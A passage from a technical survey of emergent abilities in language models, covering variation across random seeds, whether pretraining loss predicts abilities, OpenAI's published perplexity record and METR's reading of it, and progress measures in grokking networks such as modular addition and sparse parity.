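
The odds of success don't rise gradually from the smallest size. With six layers and one attention head per layer, no addition run could handle the longer numbers. With two heads, some runs could, and they did it well. Zhao and colleagues measured this change with the Wasserstein distance, which is how much scores would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The distance to the largest model's distribution dropped sharply when the second cluster appeared. It then shrank gradually, even across the size where the most common result jumped.

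They interpret the first change as the smallest size at which a network can learn the task. Most runs succeed only above a second, larger threshold. A curve with one run per size will usually show this second threshold, and readers may mistake it for the first. Finding the first takes many runs: if one run in ten succeeds, a researcher needs 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

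Even hundreds of runs leave some doubt about a minimum. A network with a success rate of about 1.5 per cent could still fail in all 200 runs. Training stopped after at most 10,000 steps on counting and 30,000 on addition, so some failed runs might have succeeded with more training. The evidence for a minimum is strongest for single-layer counting networks, which failed at every width.

### Restarting the top of a language model

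Pretraining hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started instead from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 20 times for each mixture. They tested the models on MMLU, the collection of exam questions on which Wu and Lo studied opposing trends.

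When multiple-choice questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so these models were not answering with one of the listed options. At 10 per cent, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the guessing rate. Above 20 per cent, every restart beat guessing. The larger model beat guessing on every restart with only 10 per cent, so increasing the share of relevant data had much the same effect as increasing the model's size.

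When Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the answers, the clusters remained. The loss even separated groups of poor models that had looked the same when measured by accuracy.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about pretraining, because all the restarts of a model share lower layers that had already been through Qwen's full training. The smaller model scored 39.5 per cent on MMLU before the reset, and the further training did not fully restore that score. The experiment mainly measures how often a damaged model relearns how to answer a multiple-choice question. Zhao and colleagues hope that others will look for the two clusters in models pretrained from scratch.

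### Trouble for both sides of the scoring dispute

Wei and colleagues looked for the model size at which an ability appears. In the addition task, some runs had the ability at sizes where most lacked it, so a different random seed could have changed that threshold. An ability may seem absent from smaller models only because someone trained one small model and got an unlucky seed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that a continuous score can turn a jump into steady improvement, but on these tasks the runs still fall into two clusters under such a score. The share of runs that succeed does change smoothly with model size, but no metric can measure it from a single model's answers. I think scoring explains little of the jump on these tasks, and that a size threshold still exists in a weaker sense, as the size below which no run has succeeded.

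### Fifty Pythia runs that mostly agree

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found much less variation. They produced most of the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues later used, adding nine new runs to the original one at each of the five sizes and changing both the starting weights and the order of the data. On the four benchmarks where all the models beat chance, accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

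Van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their overall size and spread, and fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five successive states. At 160 million parameters, the runs entered the third state at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only 800 steps. At 410 million, the average was 35,000 and the standard deviation about 24,000, even without the two outlying runs. The timing was consistent at four sizes but much less consistent at the largest. The states describe the weights as a whole rather than any particular ability. All the runs also used the same learning-rate schedule, which could have made some of the changes happen at similar times.

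Some individual components also appear at similar points in training across random seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine seeds for each size. The heads appeared between about steps 512 and 2,000 in every case, somewhat earlier in larger models, although their position in the network varied. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) likewise found little variation in when induction heads formed, using three seeds for each of six training set-ups.

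### How both findings can hold

Averaging over many abilities hides much of the variation between runs. In the example above, the score of a single ability at size 3 has a standard deviation of 44 points across runs. The average of 100 such abilities, each acquired independently, would have a standard deviation of only 4.4 points. Real abilities are not independent because they share components, but models that differ in what they can do can still get nearly the same total on a broad benchmark.

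Pythia runs with different random seeds can reach similar total accuracy while differing in their individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared these answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token probabilities from five of the seeds. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the runs became less alike while all of them were improving. Runs of the larger models later became more alike again, but runs of the smallest did not. Predictions of rare words varied most.

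Other models show the same contrast between totals and details:

| Source | Runs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) | Five runs, 300 million parameters | Loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008 |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) | Three runs, 3 billion parameters | Benchmark average was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 |
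| *Physics of Language Models* (2025) | Eight runs, 1.3 billion parameters | Accuracy on many individual benchmarks varied widely |

Chance also matters only over part of the size range, because outside it the runs almost all fail or almost all succeed. On the repeated-sequence task that Baherwani and colleagues gave to the Pythia models, only some of the smaller models failed. Anyone who studied only the larger sizes would have concluded that chance affects when this ability appears but not whether it does. Ten seeds can also be too few to reveal a moderate failure rate. If one run in ten fails to acquire an ability, all ten seeds will still acquire it 35 per cent of the time.

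The timing of some abilities probably depends more on chance than that of others. Looking at the previous token helps predict so much text that training strongly favors learning it early in every run. Less of the training data helps a model learn a narrower ability, and Baherwani and colleagues found that such abilities appeared at scattered steps. If training stops before some runs have learned an ability, chance also affects which final models have it.

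### Testing an indicator on more than one run

Testing an indicator on one run per model size gives very weak evidence that it predicts an ability, because anything that grows with size will tend to be higher in the models that have the ability. How far in advance the indicator appears to warn of the ability also depends partly on chance. If the indicator starts rising at the first model size and the ability appears at the third, another set of seeds might have put the ability at the second or fourth.

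A better test compares successful and failed runs of the same size, trained on the same data. Training loss would fail this test in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, because it formed a single cluster even where performance on longer sequences formed two. An indicator that fails might still forecast the share of runs that will succeed at a given size, but to forecast a particular run, it has to measure something that distinguishes that run from others of its size.

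van der Wal and colleagues attempted this by counting how many checkpoints each 410-million-parameter run spent in each of the five states. The counts accounted for almost all the variation in final accuracy, but that variation came largely from the two bad runs. They also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps for a reliable prediction.

In a larger test, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training examples fitted two rules. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every model judged at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. On strings such as "))((", which satisfy only the first rule, most models followed one rule or the other, and a few judged by the first symbol alone.

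Some models had attention heads that tracked where the nesting rule was broken. Li and colleagues identified these heads using only familiar strings, and found that models with them usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. Knowing which models had the heads improved predictions of which would apply the rule, even after accounting for the models' design and training settings. But when the researchers disabled heads of this kind, they found that some had been working against the rule, so the presence of the heads did not reliably show how a model produced its behavior.

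## Does a model's pretraining loss show which abilities it has?

Among models trained on the same data, pretraining loss predicts scores on many tests well, including some on which scores suddenly rise above chance. It is a much poorer predictor when the data differ, and it doesn't reflect what a model gains from training after pretraining. But measuring it is far easier than searching for attention heads, as Li and colleagues had to.

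Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.2 nats is a perplexity of about 9, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss itself.

### One curve for models of different sizes

The main evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained three transformers, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, recorded its loss and tested it on twelve benchmarks, which covered six kinds of task in each language: factual questions, commonsense inference, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and mathematical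 word problems.

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve for each benchmark. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if both had reached the same loss. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens, gave the same result. The scores of Meta's LLaMA models, which they read off published plots, also fit this pattern, except that the largest LLaMA model did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss.

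Plotting performance against loss puts model size and training time on a single axis. Larger models and longer training both lower loss, so an ability that appears at a certain size in one experiment and at a certain training step in another may depend on the same level of loss.

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (math word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The shared threshold is a little less striking given that two of these benchmarks are exams and the other two contain the same problems in different languages.

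Du and colleagues suggest that these four tests have a threshold because they are harder. Models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format to MMLU, improved from the beginning.

### The same threshold under continuous scores

Accuracy can create a jump of its own, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two continuous ways. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score was already improving before that. However, a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

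(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and above the threshold the models did no better than this. They had gone from confident guesses to even ones, which improves the Brier score without any knowledge of the answers. A smoothly improving Brier score is therefore evidence of gradual learning only once it is better than the score for even guessing.

They did not rescore the word problems, which count as correct only if the final answer, reached after several written steps, matches exactly. The p^L formula predicts a long flat stretch for such a test. So only the exams provide evidence of a threshold that doesn't depend on the metric.

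### Defining emergence by loss

On the strength of these results, Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If chance level counts as zero, the score on such an ability is

score(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f(L) rises as the loss L falls. When the number of training tokens is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

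L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach with that amount of data, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

In this account, the size thresholds that Wei and colleagues catalogued follow from a threshold in loss. More training data lowers the loss at every size, so the ability appears in smaller models. Du and colleagues cite the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

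Researchers have to train a model past the threshold to find η, because the formula does not supply it. The value then applies only to the corpus and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) used in that training. A loss of 2.2 on a mixture of English and Chinese therefore can't be compared directly with a loss of 2.2 on computer code.

### Why equal loss might mean equal ability

Suppose x is a question and y its correct answer. The probability that a model gives y is

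p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ(y | x))

where ℓ is the model's loss on that particular answer. Anyone who knew ℓ for every question would know how often the model answers correctly. Pretraining loss, though, is an average over the whole corpus. Two models with the same average will have the same ℓ only if training lowers the loss on different kinds of text in a fixed relation, so that a model with a given loss on web pages always has about the same loss on exam answers. Nothing in the definition of loss guarantees this. Du and colleagues point out that losses differ between documents, and that the loss on unfamiliar questions may also depend on other things, such as model size.

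Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what the relation depends on, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each training set-up they plotted the loss on one collection of text against the loss on another. The points lay close to a curve of the form

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models can reach on the two collections with the given training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one element of the set-up and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve.

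| What changed | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Large shift |
| Tokenizer | Minor |
| Architecture (transformer or Mamba) | Slight |
| Model size, context length, optimizer settings | Little or none |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that even removing duplicates from a corpus moved the curve slightly. They measured loss per byte of text instead of per token to compare tokenizers fairly. One group of models from elsewhere deviated from the curves of models with the same data and architecture, and they suspect this is because that group shares weights between its input and output layers differently.

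For the benchmarks, they tracked the loss on the correct answer. A Mamba model never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve just as well as it did on other tests. This fits the finding by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues that correct and incorrect answers tend to become more probable together.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this idea the "perplexity-capability correspondence". In their version, models pretrained on the same data that reach the same perplexity have the same abilities, even abilities that nobody can predict in advance. They take the correspondence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues and use it to treat an improvement in loss as an improvement in abilities when they test design choices on models with 4 to 268 million parameters. Because they assume the correspondence, their results are not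 further evidence for it.

### Equal perplexity in Basque, unequal abilities

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found models with nearly the same loss but clearly different abilities. They took models trained mostly on English and continued their pretraining in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, training one version of each model on only the new language and another on a mix that included 20 per cent English.

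The researchers measured perplexity on held-out text and accuracy on multiple-choice tests, both in the new language. They also wrote a test called Copain for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A Copain prompt might show several lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, then a new list. The prompt contains no instructions, so the model has to infer the rule, and knowing the new language doesn't help.

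| Starting model and new language | Perplexity, with / without English | Test accuracy (%), with / without | Copain (%), with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 / 3.58 | 34.1 / 28.9 | 43.4 / 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 42.5 / 35.2 | 47.8 / 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 55.8 / 54.8 | 42.0 / 41.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 30.8 / 26.9 | 30.8 / 27.3 |

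The 13-billion-parameter model is the clearest case. Without English, it predicted Basque text marginally better but scored 7 points lower on the Basque tests and 18 points lower on Copain. The version with English had better perplexity in three of the six comparisons and better test accuracy in all six. The effect was small for Llama 3.1, which was already much better at Basque.

In the 7-billion-parameter Basque runs, the perplexity curves with and without English looked alike throughout. Accuracy on the Basque tests jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 with English but never rose much without it. The cause arose much earlier in training. Without English, the Copain score collapsed to nearly zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly. The weights also moved seven times as far from their starting values by step 100, and fifteen times as far by step 1,000.

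Adding English only during the first tenth of training preserved most of the benefit. This model finished with 42.9 per cent accuracy on Copain and 35.1 per cent on the Basque tests, slightly above the version trained with English throughout. This supports Elhady and colleagues' explanation that the abrupt change of language damages in-context learning early in training, and the model then lacks something it needs for the Basque tests.

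Elhady and colleagues present this as a challenge to Du and colleagues. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that loss corresponds to ability among models trained on the same data, because the two versions trained on different data. But that condition matters a great deal, since a fifth of the tokens made the difference in ability, and loss on Basque text barely reflected it. Elhady and colleagues found a clearer signal in a more specific loss, perplexity on the answers to the test questions, which spiked during the same early steps in which Copain collapsed, long before the accuracies diverged.

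### What an average over tokens hides

An invented example shows how two models can have the same loss and different abilities. Suppose that 2 per cent of the tokens in a corpus are steps in calculations:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on calculation tokens | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| Loss on all other tokens | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Average loss | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Typical probability of the right calculation token | 0.14 | 0.36 |

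Model B is far better at calculation and very slightly worse at everything else, and the average is the same.

If an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it raises the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.5 in those cases, the average loss falls by only about 0.0004 nats. This is a twentieth of the standard deviation of the loss across the five 300-million-parameter runs in the previous section.

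Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average loss. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual examples that often do not appear in the aggregate curve. A model with a high loss can still be capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing Z, but it could be as able as any other model.

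### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models, so most of the evidence above comes from much smaller ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released such a record. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common measure by which developers could compare models and set shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with each level:

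| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solving long-open mathematical problems |

The differences in loss are small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37 per cent at a loss of 0.99 to 47 per cent at a loss of 0.76.

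METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the ratio of the two rates between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

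The earlier line combines an early drop with a long plateau. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also mentions two possible problems with the measurement: OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong gives a more ordinary explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

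### Abilities that grew while the loss stood still

The plateau in pretraining loss is the best evidence that this measure misses much of what a finished model can do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had roughly the same pretraining loss. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs such as correct solutions. Kaplan (2026), who released Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also distinguishes between the two stages. Pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

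The two measures also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in the best index scores to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index showed no matching change in trend. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that progress in this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes.

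Ivanov estimated the size of this other source of progress in 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's index score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model (the model before any further training). At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other material, which somewhat weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its curve. Log-perplexity and release date together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, but the sample is small, and Ivanov is not sure that the figures apply to the leading companies' unpublished models.

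### What a faster fall implies

A faster fall in loss means that new base models are improving more quickly at predicting text, and it is reasonable to expect their abilities to improve on the whole. But we cannot tell from it which abilities will appear, or when. The correspondence between loss and ability holds for fixed training data, and OpenAI's data have surely changed since GPT-3.5. Pachocki also made the matches in the table above after the models existed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but, according to 杨, says that people do not yet have tests for them.

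Equal falls in loss also do not imply equal gains in ability. All text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, which sets a floor on the loss, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where that floor is. If the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.6, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while an equal step from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what was left. With a floor of 0.3, the shares would be 12 and 17 per cent. Pachocki thinks that small reductions near the floor could bring large gains in ability.

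### A threshold without a mechanism

Even where loss marks a threshold, it doesn't show what formed in the model at that point. The models that Du and colleagues trained began to answer exam questions and solve word problems at a loss of about 2.2. Both abilities might rely on one component that forms at that point, or on several that form at about the same time, and the loss would be the same either way. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the internals of checkpoints just above and just below the threshold and test the differences with activation patching. Du and colleagues compare the threshold to grokking. They suggest that a model may have fitted some patterns, such as addition, while still fitting the corpus as a whole poorly, but they did not look for such patterns in the weights.

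Results on architecture give another reason not to infer a mechanism from loss. Mamba reads text by updating a running internal state and has no attention heads, so it can't contain the kind of induction head found in transformers. Yet Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it falls on almost the same curves as transformers trained on the same data. They leave open whether the two architectures learn similar internal solutions.

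## What did fully decoded small networks show before their scores improved?

In the small networks that researchers understand best, the solution to a task formed gradually while scores on new examples stayed flat. Researchers knew what the finished solution looked like, so they could measure how much of it was in place at each training step, which is not possible from the pretraining loss alone. Most of the evidence comes from sparse parity, where the network must tell whether the number of 1s at certain hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even, and modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.

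### Finding hidden positions in a string of bits

Boaz Barak and five colleagues studied sparse parity in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Each input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1 at random. The label is the product of the numbers at k fixed positions:

y = product of xᵢ over the k positions i in S

The training data contain only strings and labels, from which the network has to learn the set S. If n is 50 and k is 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

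Knowing only some of the three positions does not help predict the label in this task. Someone who knows two of them still guesses correctly only half the time, because the third number is equally likely to flip the label or leave it unchanged. A network's error therefore stays at one half for a long time and then drops abruptly. The loss follows the same pattern even though it is continuous, so replacing right-or-wrong marking with a finer score would not remove the jump.

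The weights are changing all the while. Take a neuron that starts with equal weights on five inputs and switches on when their sum is positive, and suppose that the label is x₁ · x₂. With a simple loss, the average push that training gives to the weight on input i is proportional to

average of (y · xᵢ if the neuron is on, and 0 if it is off)

There are only 32 possible strings, so one can calculate the push on each weight by hand. It is 6/32 for each of the two relevant inputs and −2/32 for each of the three irrelevant ones. The push on the relevant weights is three times as large in magnitude, although the neuron's output is still useless for predicting the label.

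These averages are Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the neuron's on-off pattern correlates with a product of some of the inputs. The product has k − 1 factors for a relevant input, because xᵢ · xᵢ = 1 cancels one, and k + 1 factors for an irrelevant input. Longer products correlate more weakly with a neuron of this kind, and Barak and colleagues call the difference in correlation a Fourier gap. In a large problem the gap is tiny compared with the randomness of each batch of examples, but it favours the relevant inputs at every step, so their weights slowly diverge from the rest. The loss falls only once the weights have diverged enough for the network to compute the product of the relevant inputs.

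Barak and colleagues tracked this hidden progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values, a distance that grew throughout the plateau. In his post on Windows on Theory, Barak shows the weights on the relevant inputs growing gradually while error and loss drop abruptly. This is evidence against the idea that the network finds the right positions by random search, which would leave it no closer to the solution halfway through the plateau than at the start.

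*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term "progress measure" to this work. Weight movement is a crude measure because weights also move when a network is learning something else. The case for using it here is that one can calculate from the task alone which weights will grow. Barak and colleagues also found that networks trained on a small, fixed set of strings showed grokking, meaning that they fitted the training strings first and learned the rule much later.

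### Adding numbers by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of a grokking network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained the network on a random 30 per cent of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest.

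The network processed all the training pairs at every step, so one epoch (a pass through the training data) was one step. The researchers used weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step unless the data push it back up. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs.

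To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues worked backwards from its final weights. They found that it turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them then combine the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry. With w = 2πk/113:

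cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

This amounts to rotating by a and then by b. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a logit, the score from which it calculates the answer's probability. The logit is a weighted sum, over a few frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus, here 113. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is true only of the right answer.

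A smaller modulus makes this easy to check. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer is 2:

| Candidate answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding a second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. The same happens modulo 113. An answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the right answer's, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

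The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its logits. Nanda and colleagues then tested this description by intervening. When they removed every other frequency from the logits, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the parts of the neurons' output that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). This is better evidence of faithfulness than most descriptions of a network's mechanism have.

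### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these interventions into two progress measures and applied them throughout training.

The restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything from its logits except the five key frequencies and a constant. A low restricted loss means that the rotation method alone would give good answers. Separating the frequencies requires the network's outputs on all 12,769 pairs. The paper does not specify which pairs it averages the loss over, but it compares the result with the test loss.

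They calculated the excluded loss in the opposite way, by deleting the key frequencies and keeping the rest. They measured it on the training pairs, which the network can answer by memorisation as well as by rotation. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting five should hardly affect them. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network is relying less on memorisation and more on rotation to answer the training pairs.

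The two measures, together with the sum of the squared weights, divided training into three phases:

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
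| Sum of squared weights | – | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

Test performance jumped during cleanup, after the rotation circuit had formed. Before that, the memorised part of the network added enough noise to its answers on new pairs to outweigh the circuit's contribution. When Nanda and colleagues removed that noise by hand, accuracy improved earlier in training. So for thousands of epochs, the network got new pairs wrong even though it contained a method that worked on them.

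Four more runs with other seeds went through the same phases. All five finished memorising around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times.

### Why the memorised answers fade

Weight decay is the main reason that the network changes methods, according to Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A network with perfect training accuracy still has something to gain, because larger logits make it more confident and lower its loss further. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training minimises the total

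loss on the training data + α · ½ · (parameter norm)²

where the parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient, in this account, if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. Training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient of two circuits that both fit the training data.

Grokking then needs three conditions: the network has both a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a minimal simulation in which two fixed tables of answers stood in for the circuits and training adjusted only how strongly each counted. With all three conditions, test loss fell long after training loss. When the generalising table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When training strengthened both tables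 equally quickly, test loss fell from the start.

A gradual shift between circuits can change accuracy abruptly. Suppose that, on an unseen pair, the generalising circuit adds s to the logit of the right answer, the memorising circuit adds m to that of one wrong answer, and the other answers are negligible. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(m − s)):

| s | m | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
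|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.002 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Both circuits change in equal steps, yet the network goes from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right in the middle of the table. The loss in the table falls from the first row onwards, whereas the real network's test loss stayed flat during circuit formation and then dropped. A steady shift from one circuit to the other therefore explains the jump in accuracy better than the shape of the test loss. Explaining the test loss also requires the memorised part to shrink faster towards the end, which would fit the sharp fall in squared weights that Nanda and colleagues saw during cleanup.

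### Making a network forget the rule

The efficiency account predicts that memorising needs a smaller parameter norm than generalising when the training set is below some critical size. A memorising circuit needs a larger norm as the training set grows because it has to store every new example, while a generalising circuit doesn't because it already gives the right answer to new examples.

Varma and colleagues first studied memorisation and generalisation in separate networks. They trained some networks on randomly labelled examples, which can only be memorised, and others on large datasets, which made them generalise almost exclusively. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce logits of a given size, but the generalising networks did not.

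They then predicted that a network which had already learned the rule would lose it if training continued on a small enough subset of the same examples. They call this ungrokking, and it differs from the common kind of forgetting, in which a network trains on new material. Networks that had scored 100 per cent on modular addition fell to nearly zero on the test pairs, while still answering every training pair correctly. Test accuracy dropped sharply when the subset was below a certain size, and this size did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory had also predicted. The researchers also found ungrokking on many other arithmetic and algebraic tasks.

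The other new behaviour, semi-grokking, should occur near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. Test accuracy then rises late but stops partway. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, and one run settled at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully, and the researchers suspect that some of the six would also have generalised fully with more training.

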